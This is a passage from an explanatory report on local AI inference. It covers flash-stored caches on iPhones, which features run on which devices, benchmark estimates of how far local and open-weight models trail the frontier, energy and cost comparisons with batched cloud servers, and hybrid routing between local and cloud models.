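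Krause also moved most of the KV cache to flash. With a million tokens of text, the cache takes up 13.1 GB, more than all of the phone's DRAM. The software keeps a short summary of each group of four tokens in memory, uses the summaries to find the relevant passages, and fetches their full keys and values from flash. In a test with 64 questions about very long texts, the model answered 51 correctly with the whole cache available, 54 when it kept the equivalent of 65,536 tokens in memory, and 47 when it kept 16,384. The differences are small enough to be chance, although keeping only 16,384 tokens may well have reduced accuracy.

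Reading such a long text on a phone is still slow. In Krause's test, the iPhone took about four and a half minutes to read 16,384 more tokens after a million-token document. It answered a question about that document at 9.9 tokens per second, but with a fan and the processed document already saved.

Apple's argument about flash therefore holds for an ordinary mixture of experts, like the one Shams ran, but is too strong for a model trained to reuse experts. Apple had other reasons to be cautious, though. Its model has to share a phone with other apps all day, and a 56 GB download would fill more than a fifth of a 256 GB iPhone. On a MacBook Air, Millie 2 needed up to 6.8 GiB of memory while generating text, over three times as much as Core Advanced and its safety models took up on Simon's Mac.

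The same approach works for even larger models on laptops. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) describes running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 748.5 billion parameters, on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory. The parts used for every token take up 7.6 GiB. The whole model takes up 337.6 GiB of storage, more than a 256 GB drive can hold.

### Google's lookup tables

Some weights are easier to keep in flash because the software can determine in advance which ones it will need. An embedding table has one row of numbers for each token, so once the software splits the text into tokens, it can look up the right rows without predicting anything. More than a quarter of the parameters in Krause's model are in tables of this kind, indexed by pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens.

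Google's small open-weight Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, rely on the same property. Each has an extra embedding table for every layer. E2B has about 5 billion parameters in total but only about 2.3 billion outside the tables, and E4B has about 8 billion in total and 4.5 billion outside them. The "E" stands for "effective" and refers to the smaller number. Unlike Apple's routed experts, the weights outside the tables are the same for every request, so the phone doesn't need a step that selects which part of the model to load.

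Gemini Nano, the model that Google builds into Android phones, started with a simpler design. The first version, from 2023, came in two sizes, with 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each. The larger one needs about 1.6 GB for its weights, twice as much as Apple's 2025 model, which has nearly as many parameters. Patel and Singh report that by 2026, high-end phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run 4-bit models with up to about 4 billion parameters.

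### Which features run on which devices

Apple divides its features between the device and its servers mainly by how demanding they are.

| Feature | Where it runs |
|---|---|
| Siri's new voices and improved dictation | On the device, with Core Advanced |
| Summarising, classifying and extracting text in apps that use Apple's on-device model | On the device |
| Creating and editing images, including Genmoji (custom emoji) | On Apple's servers |
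| Complex reasoning and multi-step tasks with tools | On Apple's servers, including Nvidia chips in Google's data centres |

Siri therefore still uses servers for its hardest tasks, even with a 20-billion-parameter model on the phone. Apps can also use the server models, but according to Simon, the developer has to select them explicitly.

Some of Apple's AI features don't run on older iPhones. Apple Intelligence runs on the iPhone 15 Pro, which has 8 GB of DRAM, but has never run on the standard iPhone 15 from 2023, which has 6 GB. The German technology site ComputerBase reports in *Apple Foundation Modelle* that Apple's strongest local model needs at least an iPhone 17 Pro, or certain iPads and Macs. That excludes the iPhone 16 Pro, which was less than two years old when Apple announced the model.

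The iPhone 17 Pro was also the first Pro model with 12 GB of DRAM, so memory is the obvious explanation, though it may not be the only one. If Core Advanced needs about as much memory on a phone as on Simon's Mac, it could fit in an 8 GB phone's memory, with less room for other apps. Slower storage or an older Neural Engine could also have ruled out the iPhone 16 Pro. Apple says only that the model is for its "most capable" chips.

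Google set a similar memory limit in 2024. It put Gemini Nano on the Pixel 8 Pro, which has 12 GB, but at first withheld it from the Pixel 8, which has the same processor and 8 GB. A few months later it offered the model on the Pixel 8 as an option for developers. A company sets this kind of limit partly by judging how much memory it is willing to take from other apps.

Microsoft publishes a minimum specification instead. When it introduced the Copilot+ PC label in 2024, it required 16 GB of DRAM, 256 GB of storage and an NPU with at least 40 TOPS. That much memory leaves room for a small model alongside Windows and other programs. The specification sets no minimum for memory bandwidth, so two laptops with the same label can generate text at very different speeds. It also excludes a desktop with a powerful graphics card and no NPU, even though that computer could run a much larger model.

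## What benchmark trends show about the lag behind the frontier

Developers can fit a better model into the same memory than they could two years ago. Benchmark scores measure this improvement and how far such models lag behind the frontier. The lag depends on the device, the benchmark and the rule for deciding when two models are equally good.

### Gaming cards

In August 2025, Epoch AI published the most systematic estimate of the lag for consumer hardware. It used its memory calculation to set a model size limit for each generation of gaming card, then searched public leaderboards for the best open-weight models under those limits. It drew one trend line through these models' record scores and another through those of frontier models, and measured the average distance between the lines.

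The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. It was 6.3 months on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers.

The three shorter figures are not fully independent, because the index includes both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI also warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The one-year lag on LM Arena may be closer to what a user would notice, because it is based on user votes, which have their own flaws, but developers can't train on the questions in advance. That lag was shrinking, as the best models for a gaming card gained 125 points a year on LM Arena while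 frontier models gained 80.

All of this describes 2025. Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models* includes several later studies but no newer estimate for consumer hardware.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, allows a rough check. In data that Epoch AI published in May 2026, a 35-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, small enough for an RTX 5090 at 4 bits, scores 144.9. Alibaba released it in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 ten months earlier, so by these figures the Qwen model was more than ten months behind. But its true score could be anywhere from 141 to 151, so the lag could be much shorter. The comparison also uses only one model small enough for a gaming card, and its score comes from a hosted version rather than one running on such a card.

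### A laptop with the same memory for two years

The estimate for gaming cards reflects both better models and an increase in the best card's memory from 24 to 32 GB, which let it hold larger models. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, avoids this problem by using Apple's highest-memory MacBook Pro, which had 128 GB in both May 2024 and May 2026.

For each of five dates, the article lists the best open-weight model that had been released by then, fit in 128 GB and generated at least 5 tokens per second. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis index, converted to the same version.

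| Date | Model | Parameters | Size on the laptop | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | about 40 GB | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 72 billion | about 40 GB | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | about 40 GB | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion, 5 billion active | 63 GB | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion, 13 billion active | 81 GB | 47 |

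The rise from 10 to 47 comes almost entirely from better models and better ways of compressing them, not from new chips. The laptop's memory bandwidth did rise from 400 to 614 GB per second, but the newer models would pass the speed test without that increase. Even if each of DeepSeek V4 Flash's 13 billion active parameters took up a full byte, the 2024 laptop could read them all 30 times a second, well above the minimum of 5.

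It is harder to say how fast that progress was. The article calculates that "intelligence" doubled every 10.7 months and compares this with Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. But a score of 20 doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 10. Artificial Analysis also changed its index twice during the period, and early models scored much higher on the older versions, so the ratio would have been different on those versions.

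The jump in 2025 also looks more sudden than it was. By the article's rule, the entry for March 2025 should be at least 16, since Qwen 2.5 72B was still available. Alibaba had just released QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that easily fits in 128 GB. In Epoch AI's data, it scores 48 on an older version of the index, compared with 26 for the ordinary Qwen2.5 32B.

DeepSeek V4 Flash may not be the winner for May 2026, either. Artificial Analysis tests models on servers at full precision, and the article estimates that a 4-bit copy loses 1 to 3 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash fits on the laptop only with most of its weights at about 2 bits, which loses slightly more. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and takes up 15 GB at 4 bits. It would fit on a 24 GB gaming card, so the laptop's extra 100 GB of memory gave practically no advantage on this index.

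The article includes no closed models, so it doesn't give a lag behind the frontier, but it can still narrow the range. A 128 GB laptop can hold any model that a gaming card can, so the laptop's lag should be no longer than the card's.

### Fewer parameters for the same score

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure the same kind of progress for models of every size. They define a model's capability density as

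effective parameters ÷ actual parameters.

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to reach the same score. If a model with 4 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 12 divided by 4, or 3.

To find the effective number of parameters, the researchers trained small models of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and measured how well each predicted the correct answers to benchmark questions. They then derived a formula for how the prediction error falls as a model grows. Because these small models did little better than guessing on the benchmarks, the researchers used larger, well-trained models to relate prediction error to benchmark scores. They can convert any score into a number of parameters by working backwards through both steps, assuming the reference model trains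 on a trillion tokens.

They applied this measure to 29 open models released since early 2023, using five benchmarks of knowledge, logic, mathematics and coding. The first Llama model had a density below 0.1, and by 2024 the best models had reached about 3. The highest density doubled roughly every 3.3 months, so after that time a developer could match a given score with half as many parameters. Tsinghua University, where much of the team works, has since announced the study's publication in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

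If this "densing law" held exactly, a 4-billion-parameter model, a comfortable size for a phone, would match a 27-billion-parameter model released about nine months earlier. New chips would add little to this pace. Xiao and colleagues cite an estimate that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, and including that gain shortens the doubling time only from about 100 days to 88.

The exact rate is uncertain. The researchers say that it depends on the choice of benchmarks, that test questions may have leaked into training data, and that some developers tune their models so heavily for benchmarks that the scores are inflated. All of these problems could make progress look faster than it is. The study also covers only base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into assistants or reasoning models.

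Part of the gain comes from more training. The first Llama models were trained on at most 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, while the reference model stays at one trillion. A company can keep training small models for longer, but each extra trillion tokens is likely to help less than the one before. Only one of the compressed models in the study was denser than the model it was shrunk from, possibly because the others had too little training afterwards.

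### Factual recall

A more fundamental objection is that some abilities may not compress into smaller models. Bojie Li (2026) argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that a model can learn to reason more efficiently but has to store each unrelated fact separately. For example, a model can't work out the year a particular Taiwanese university opened by reasoning alone.

Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts ranging from well known to very obscure and tested open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Larger models answered more of them correctly. If recall followed the densing law, the share of correct answers at a fixed model size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. It rose by about 0.1, too little to distinguish from no change.

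Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's analysis and found serious faults in it. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and the code did not calculate scores the way the paper described. But the result about recall over time held in every variation they tried. They disagree with Li that this result refutes the densing law, which they think was never meant to cover the recall of rare facts. They still call the original densing study "very suspect", without giving reasons.

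That reading seems right, although one of the five benchmarks behind the densing law, MMLU, does test knowledge. MMLU covers standard subjects with multiple-choice questions, and a small model can do well on those without knowing much about obscure people and places.

This limit is serious for local models. Li cites estimates that a model can store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A phone model with 4 billion parameters would then hold at most 1 to 2 GB of facts, against 250 to 500 GB for a model with a trillion. Compression lowers the limit, because a weight stored in 2 bits, as in Apple's models, can't hold more than 2 bits of information. Li found that the total size of a mixture-of-experts model predicts its knowledge better than the number of parameters it uses per token, so such a model can hold more knowledge than its speed suggests. On the laptop, DeepSeek V4 Flash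 probably stores far more factual knowledge than Qwen3.6 27B, despite their nearly equal scores.

An app can look up facts that its model lacks, but then it needs an internet connection or a database on the device.

### Phones

The evidence for phones is the weakest. Apple announced its 2026 on-device models without standard benchmark scores, and Epoch AI's study covers gaming graphics cards but not phones. However, its data include a few models small enough for a phone, which allow a crude estimate of the lag.

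A phone-sized model's lag behind the frontier can differ by benchmark. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, from August 2025, has 4.2 billion parameters and needs about 2.3 GB of memory at 4 bits. It scored 61.1% on GPQA-Diamond. OpenAI's o1-mini, the first frontier model in the data to beat that score, came out almost 11 months earlier. On MMLU-Pro, Hunyuan-4B scored 51.9%, which Claude 3 Opus had beaten 17 months earlier. GPT-4 may well have beaten it even sooner, but the data have no MMLU-Pro score for GPT-4, so 17 months is the minimum lag on that test.

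Even the shorter figure may be unreliable. Tencent released a 7-billion-parameter version on the same day, and it scored slightly lower on GPQA-Diamond than the smaller one. LG's EXAONE Deep, with 7.8 billion parameters, scored 62.6% in March 2025, only six months after o1-mini reached 62%. A model of that size is unlikely to have been closer to the frontier than the typical model for a large gaming card, so tuning for the test is a more likely explanation. Epoch AI was also looking for the best models for a gaming card, so its selection may leave out small models that did better.

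Several of these small models also get their benchmark scores by writing out long reasoning before answering. This can take 15 minutes or more on a phone, and few people would wait that long, so the quality they get in practice is lower than the scores indicate.

Running models from flash storage could shorten the lag. Krause's compressed version of a 177-billion-parameter model, which runs this way on an iPhone, is probably much better than any model that fits in the phone's DRAM. But Krause compares it with the uncompressed original, so the results don't show how far it lags behind the frontier.

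### Open-weight models that need a server

The best-known lag figures are for open-weight models of any size and don't apply to home computers, though news reports can give the impression that they do. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to its model page. At 4 bits, they take up about 590 GB, more than four times the memory of the largest MacBook Pro and more than 18 times that of an RTX 5090. The 55 billion parameters that Ergo uses for a single token would nearly fill the RTX 5090 on their own. DeepSeek V4 Pro is larger, with 1.6 trillion parameters.

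Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months on the ECI between January and May 2026. For each day, it identified the most recent frontier model that was not clearly better than the best open-weight model, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

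The newest figures, for 3 December 2026, come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) and use an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

A lag of this kind grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. A lag measured on launch day will therefore be shorter than an average over several months, such as Epoch AI's. Both probably understate the lag behind the best existing models, because companies often have stronger models that they haven't released.

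Researchers disagree about whether open models are catching up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the era of AI agents. The paper concludes that the time halves with each era.

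Three eras is a small sample, and the result depends on where each one begins. If the last era started with GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, the catch-up time would be 6 months. The result depends even more on how catching up is defined. Cloutier and colleagues say that open models did not close the gap with GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the previous year, until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. By Raschka's method, the same Llama model was only 71 days behind the frontier when it came out. On the ECI, the lag averaged three months up to October 2025 and grew slightly to four months in early 2026.

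In hacking skills the lag is a little longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put it at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated 6 to 7 months in October for a newer model, GLM-5.3. The two used different tests, so the later estimate doesn't necessarily mean the gap widened again. AISI cautioned that its results could not be used to predict when open models would match the unusually large advances in hacking that two closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.3's predecessor significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

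### Public and private tests

Many of these scores come from public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read. A developer can train a model on those questions or, more often, on many similar ones. The questions in private benchmarks are secret, which makes such training harder.

In 2026, open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind closed models across eight private benchmarks, compared with 4 to 6 months across nine public ones. The lag is the time between the first closed model and the first open one passing a given score, measured at a series of scores usually five percentage points apart. On both kinds of benchmark, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since.

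Some of the difference may be an artefact of the testing. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty software can lower the scores. Some of the "private" benchmarks are also only partly private. But Epoch AI also reports that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and gives tuning for public benchmarks as a plausible reason. The longer lag estimates are probably the better guide to how the models perform on unfamiliar work.

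None of this directly measures models for phones or gaming cards. If the lag for gaming-card models grew in the same proportion on private tests, it would rise from seven months on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro to about 13, close to the 12.4 months Epoch AI found with user votes.

The table gives the best available figure for each kind of device.

| Device | Lag behind the frontier | Quality of the evidence |
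|---|---|---|
| Phone | No good estimate. One model was about 11 months behind on one test and at least 17 on another in August 2025 | Very weak |
| Laptop with 128 GB | No direct estimate. Probably between the figures for a server and a gaming card | Weak |
| Gaming card with 24 to 32 GB | 6 to 12 months in August 2025 | Fair, but more than a year old |
| Server, for open-weight models of any size | 3 months in December 2026 on one index, 4 to 6 months on another in early 2026, and 8 to 10 months on private tests | Good on public tests, fair on private ones |

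There is also no estimate for an ordinary laptop with 16 GB of memory. It can hold the smaller models in the gaming-card study but not those with about 30 billion parameters, so neither the 128 GB laptop row nor the gaming-card row applies to it.

### Long tasks and long texts

Most benchmark questions are short, but an AI agent may work through hundreds of steps, and an early mistake can ruin the steps that follow. AISI tests both kinds of work. On 70 narrow hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched a model from almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was about seven months older and was not the best closed model even then. AISI regards the long-task results as weaker evidence because it has fewer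 long tests.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a shorter lag, about 4.4 months, using data from the research group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete. At any given time, closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models could. Benchmark scores can also miss things that matter in daily work. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but the researchers still prefer Fable for their own work, partly because of the software around it.

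Long texts are also harder to handle on a home computer than on the servers testers use, which have plenty of memory. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, models on the MacBook Pro write 30 to 50% more slowly once the text passes about 10,000 tokens, and the larger ones become barely usable beyond 64,000. Epoch AI's model size limits for gaming cards are based on only about 8,000 tokens of text.

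Agents need far more tokens. AISI allowed up to 100 million for each attempt at the network attack. Just reading that many would take a phone almost 20 hours, even at 1,400 tokens per second, the fastest reading speed Cai's group measured on a phone with a 7-billion-parameter model.

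## What comparisons of local and cloud inference show

A model a year behind the frontier can still summarise an email. To find out how many requests local models can handle, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues from Stanford University and the cloud company Together AI ran more than 20 models on about a million questions. They concluded in *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) that local models could answer 88.7% of the questions, though that doesn't mean a phone could answer that many.

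### What the 88.7% figure measures

Only about half of the questions represent everyday use. These half a million came from WildChat, a record of prompts that people typed into ChatGPT. Another half a million came from NaturalReasoning, a collection of problems in subjects such as mathematics and physics, with reference answers. The remaining 38,500 or so were multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks.

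The researchers called a model local if it used at most 20 billion parameters per token, however much memory it needed. They counted a question as answerable if any of the models got it right, so a user would have to pick the right model every time to reach 88.7%, and single models scored much lower.

| Model | Weights at 4 bits | Share answered |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the 20+ models for each question | | 88.7% |
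| gpt-oss-120B | 63 GB | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | about 8 GB | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | about 4.4 GB | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | about 2.2 GB | 49.6% |

On an iPhone 16 Pro, a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B answered 38% of a smaller set of questions and took 37 seconds for each.

A large group of models also benefits from luck when only the best answer counts. MMLU-Pro, one of the benchmarks, gives ten choices per question, so if 20 models guessed at random and independently, at least one would be right 88% of the time. The effect is smaller for real models because they know more than a random guesser and tend to make the same mistakes, but the pool of local models did beat the best of three frontier models on all three reasoning tests. The researchers attribute this to picking the best of many answers.

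The team also reports conflicting figures for reasoning. It credits the pool of local models with 88.3% on NaturalReasoning, but elsewhere reports that at least one local model solved 63.0%. When the team simulated a combined local and cloud system, it used a share of 80.7%, the average of the 63.0% for reasoning and 98.4% for chat.

### How the team judged the answers

For chat, a local model "could answer" a query if an AI judge rated its answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The paper names GPT-4o as the judge in one place and Qwen3-235B in another. If Qwen3-235B was the judge, it was comparing the local answers with its own.

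This test can't distinguish a good model from the best ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B won or tied 89.2% of the time, compared with 81.9% for GPT-5, OpenAI's frontier model at the time. The tests with fixed answers show a clearer gap between local and closed models. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the best local model scored 50.5% and the best closed model scored 66.5%.

How well local models perform also depends on the type of work. They did well on prompts about the arts, design, sports, entertainment or media, which made up nearly half of the chat prompts. But only about 41% of the reasoning problems in architecture and engineering were solved by at least one local model.

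Each question was also separate from the others, which makes small models look better than they would on tasks with many steps. If a single error ruins a 20-step task, a model that gets 99% of steps right completes 82% of such tasks, and one that gets 95% right completes only 36%.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues added 245 multi-step tasks. The open-weight model MiniMax-M2.5 completed 37.5% of the 80 command-line tasks among them on a Mac and 39.7% on a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The Mac took about 11 times as long. Because both computers ran the same model, the comparison shows that compressing the model reduced accuracy only slightly. It does not show that local models can match frontier models on long tasks.

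There is therefore good evidence that a well-equipped laptop can handle many short requests for writing or advice instead of the cloud. The evidence is much weaker for phones, technical problems and agents.

### Accuracy per watt

The study's main metric, intelligence per watt, is

share of questions answered correctly ÷ average power in watts.

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. The 2023 figure is for Mixtral 8x7B on an Nvidia workstation card, which answered 23.2% of the questions correctly. The 2025 figure is for gpt-oss-120B on a Mac with an M4 Max chip, which answered 71.3% correctly. Higher accuracy contributed a factor of 3.1 and lower power a factor of 1.7. Because the 2023 card had 24 GB of memory and the 2025 computer had 128 GB, the comparison doesn't show how much a given device improved.

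Accuracy per watt also doesn't account for how long a task takes. If two chips are equally accurate, one that draws half the power but takes four times as long uses twice the energy, yet it scores higher on this metric. In the command-line test, the Mac had 3.7 times the server's accuracy per watt but used 2.9 times as much energy per task. Battery drain and electricity bills depend on energy, so accuracy per joule is the more useful measure.

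When each chip handled one request at a time, Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip was 1.4 times as efficient as the M4 Max per watt and 1.6 to 2.3 times as efficient per joule. The Mac's figures look doubtful, however, because they imply that its GPU drew about 350 watts with the Qwen3 models. The lowest power rating listed for the main test machines is 145 watts, which must be the Mac's because all the others are rated at 295 watts or more. At 145 watts, the Mac would have been at least as efficient per joule as the B200 on those models.

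The data centre's larger advantage comes from handling many requests at once.

### One fetch of the weights for 64 users

A phone uses each fetch of the weights for one person, while a server can gather 64 conversations into a batch and write the next token for all of them with one fetch. The energy per token is then roughly

energy shared by the batch ÷ number of users + energy for each user's own work.

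The shared part includes fetching the weights and keeping the chip switched on, while each user's own part includes the arithmetic and reading that user's KV cache.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) measured this with Qwen3-8B on one H100. The table also includes the best result Cai's group got for a slightly smaller model on a phone.

| Chip | Users at once | Energy per written token |
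|---|---|---|
| OnePlus 15 phone | 1 | about 0.4 joules |
| H100 | 1 | 4.70 joules |
| H100 | 16 | 0.32 joules |
| H100 | 64 | 0.10 joules |

A simple formula reproduces all three H100 figures: each token takes 0.03 joules plus an equal share of 4.67 joules divided among the users. By this formula, the server uses less energy per token than the phone once it has about 13 users. With one user, the server uses almost 12 times as much as the phone.

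The H100 figures leave out cooling, networking and the rest of the server, but even if those doubled the total, the H100 would use only half as much energy as the phone at a batch size of 64. The server also ran the model at 16 bits, while the phone had the advantage of 4-bit weights. On the B200, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that batches of 64 cut the energy per query 11- to 20-fold, far more than any plausible error in the Mac's power readings.

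Batching requests also lowers the hardware cost per token. Verma calculated that an H100 rented at $4 an hour cost $7.96 per million written tokens with one user and $0.11 with 128. Each user waited 2.8 seconds in the batch of 128, compared with 1.8 seconds for a single request. When new requests could join as others finished, the cost fell to about $0.06.

A phone can't match the cloud price of 6 cents per million tokens if the cost of the phone is included. At 17 tokens per second, it needs over 16 hours to generate a million tokens. Even if it ran day and night, it would have to cost no more than about $34 a year to match that price. Phones are used for other things most of the day, so the actual limit is lower.

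Batching helps less with long texts, because users can share the weights but not their KV caches, and because reading a long prompt already keeps the processor busy. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) found that batches of 16 cut the energy per token 6.3-fold with a context of 512 tokens and answers of 10 tokens. With a context of about 4,000 tokens, the reduction was only 1.17-fold. Long caches also limit batch size. Verma calculates that an H100 running Qwen3-14B has room for 119 conversations of 2,048 tokens but only 7 of 32,768. A cloud company with few users, or with many users who send long documents, therefore loses much of its advantage from batching.

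### When a device still wins

For someone who already owns the phone, the only extra cost is electricity. At 0.4 joules per token, generating a million tokens takes about 0.11 kilowatt-hours, which costs roughly 2 cents. In August 2025, hosting companies charged about 14 cents per million output tokens for Qwen3-8B, according to the prices Saad-Falcon's group used.

That saving is large in percentage terms but tiny in dollars. Someone who summarises 50 emails a day, with 1,000 tokens in each email and 200 in each summary, would pay a little over $1 a year for the cloud version. The saving is much larger compared with a frontier model, but most of it then comes from using a smaller model, which is also cheap in the cloud. *OpenJarvis* (2026), a study of personal AI agents, reports fees about 800 times lower for local set-ups, with accuracy 3.2 percentage points lower. Those fees exclude hardware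 and electricity.

Running a model locally avoids network delay, but this rarely makes a long answer arrive sooner. In one of Verma's tests, a moderately busy H100 generated a token for each user about every 24 milliseconds. At that rate, a 200-token summary would take about 5 seconds, compared with 12 seconds on the OnePlus 15, so a tenth of a second of network delay hardly matters. The delay matters more for dictation or for suggesting the next word. An agent that makes many short calls may also benefit from running locally, and the local set-ups in *OpenJarvis* finished such work about four times as fast as the cloud ones.

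Poor connections strengthen the case for local processing. In *A Cloud-Edge System for Multimodal Clinical Screening in Resource-Constrained Rural Settings* (2026), systems that ran entirely in the cloud took 1.4 to 3.9 times as long on a bad connection as on a good one. A version that did part of the work locally and sent about 6.5 KB of results to the cloud took 25 to 30 seconds with one cloud model, whatever the connection.

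Privacy and offline use are stronger reasons to run a model locally than saving money. But even if a prompt never leaves the device, other apps or malware on the device may still read it.

### Buying hardware while cloud prices fall

The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye's analysis for Epoch AI, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). They estimate that OpenAI's o3 cost 30 cents per question to score 75% on GPQA-Diamond. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year.

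Suppose someone buys a $500 graphics card to avoid paying $50 a month for cloud AI. At constant prices, the card pays for itself in ten months, ignoring electricity. If the price of the same work falls steadily by a factor of 13 each year, all the fees the card could ever save add up to

first year's fees at today's price ÷ ln 13,

or about 4.7 months' worth. That is $235, so the card never pays for itself.

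The 13-fold rate is probably too fast for this purpose, because local models mostly offer abilities that have been available for a while. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, and that the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. Even at the slower rate, the card would save only about $390.

This assumes that the user keeps doing the same work at the same quality. Many people will switch to better cloud models as they appear, and their bills may not fall. The owner of a card can also download better models for free. Even so, expected savings are a poor reason for most people to buy hardware. A much heavier user, or someone who needs the card for games anyway, may reach a different conclusion.

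### Sending only the hard requests to the cloud

A user can combine local and cloud models. In hybrid routing, a small program called a router estimates how hard each request is, then sends easy ones to the local model and the rest to the cloud. Other systems run the local model first and call the cloud if its answer looks unreliable. Apple uses a simpler method to divide work between phone and server, based mainly on the type of task.

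Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80.2 million requests. Four small models ran on M4 Max chips, and Qwen3-235B ran on a server chip in batches of 16. Compared with sending every request to the large model, a perfect router would cut energy use by 80.4% and cost by 73.8%. A router that is right 80% of the time would cut energy use by 64.3% and cost by 59.0%.

Those figures are too favourable to local devices. The simulation sends every misrouted request to the large model, so a mistake wastes some energy but never leaves the user with a bad answer. A real router will sometimes send a request to a small model that answers it wrongly. The cost figures also use hosting companies' prices for the small models, so they don't measure the cost of local hardware. The researchers note that most of the gain comes from using smaller models. A cloud company could run those models in large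 batches and would probably save even more energy.

Experiments with real systems found smaller savings. In *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026), a trained router divided conversations with text and images between Microsoft's Phi-3-mini on the device and GPT-4o in the cloud. The combined system matched the quality of GPT-4o alone at 45% lower cost and with 35% less delay. Both models are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

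Agent tasks are harder to split between local and cloud models. In *AgBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents on personal devices, some hybrid set-ups cost more in cloud fees than using the cloud alone. The cloud model still had to read the task and the local model's results before choosing the next step. One set-up with an RTX 5090 sent fewer tokens to the cloud but cost more, because fewer of them qualified for the discount on text the cloud had already processed and because the cloud model wrote more.

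Even when fees fall, the saving may not cover the hardware. The hybrid system in *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) roughly halved cloud fees, which saved 11 cents per 1,000 queries. Recovering the price of a $500 graphics card would take about 4.7 million queries, or 129 years at 100 queries a day.

Weaker answers can also create work for people. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compared Claude with an open-weight model running on a company's own hardware. Running everything locally cut infrastructure and operating costs by 61%, but the total saving was 35% after including the labour needed to fix the extra defects. Sending only the hardest work to Claude saved 26% and left fewer defects to fix. The study didn't test home computers, but people who use local models at home can also lose time checking and correcting the output.

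### How much AI use happens on devices

Saad-Falcon and colleagues say that the cloud handles most requests. *AI's future is being split between device and cloud* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a shift towards local devices and companies' own systems. Neither gives a figure. A brief news search found no measurement of the cloud's share of requests, though one may exist.

Local use is hard to count because a model that runs offline doesn't have to send usage data. Download figures for open-weight models are a poor substitute because companies download the same models to run on servers, and a single copy may answer thousands of requests or none. The 88.7% figure estimates what local models could do, not what people use them for.

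## What production, price and shipment records show

Company and analyst figures on chips, memory and phones help show who is getting hardware that can run a useful model. The requests that people run on their own devices are hard to count.

The figures differ in reliability. Memory makers' accounts are the most reliable because they are records. Quarterly phone shipment figures from IDC, a market research firm, are nearly as reliable, although the first release is preliminary. TrendForce estimates the memory prices that buyers and sellers negotiate in private. The figures for how TSMC's 2 nm wafers are divided among its customers come from a single consultant.

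### Why phone chips moved to 2 nm

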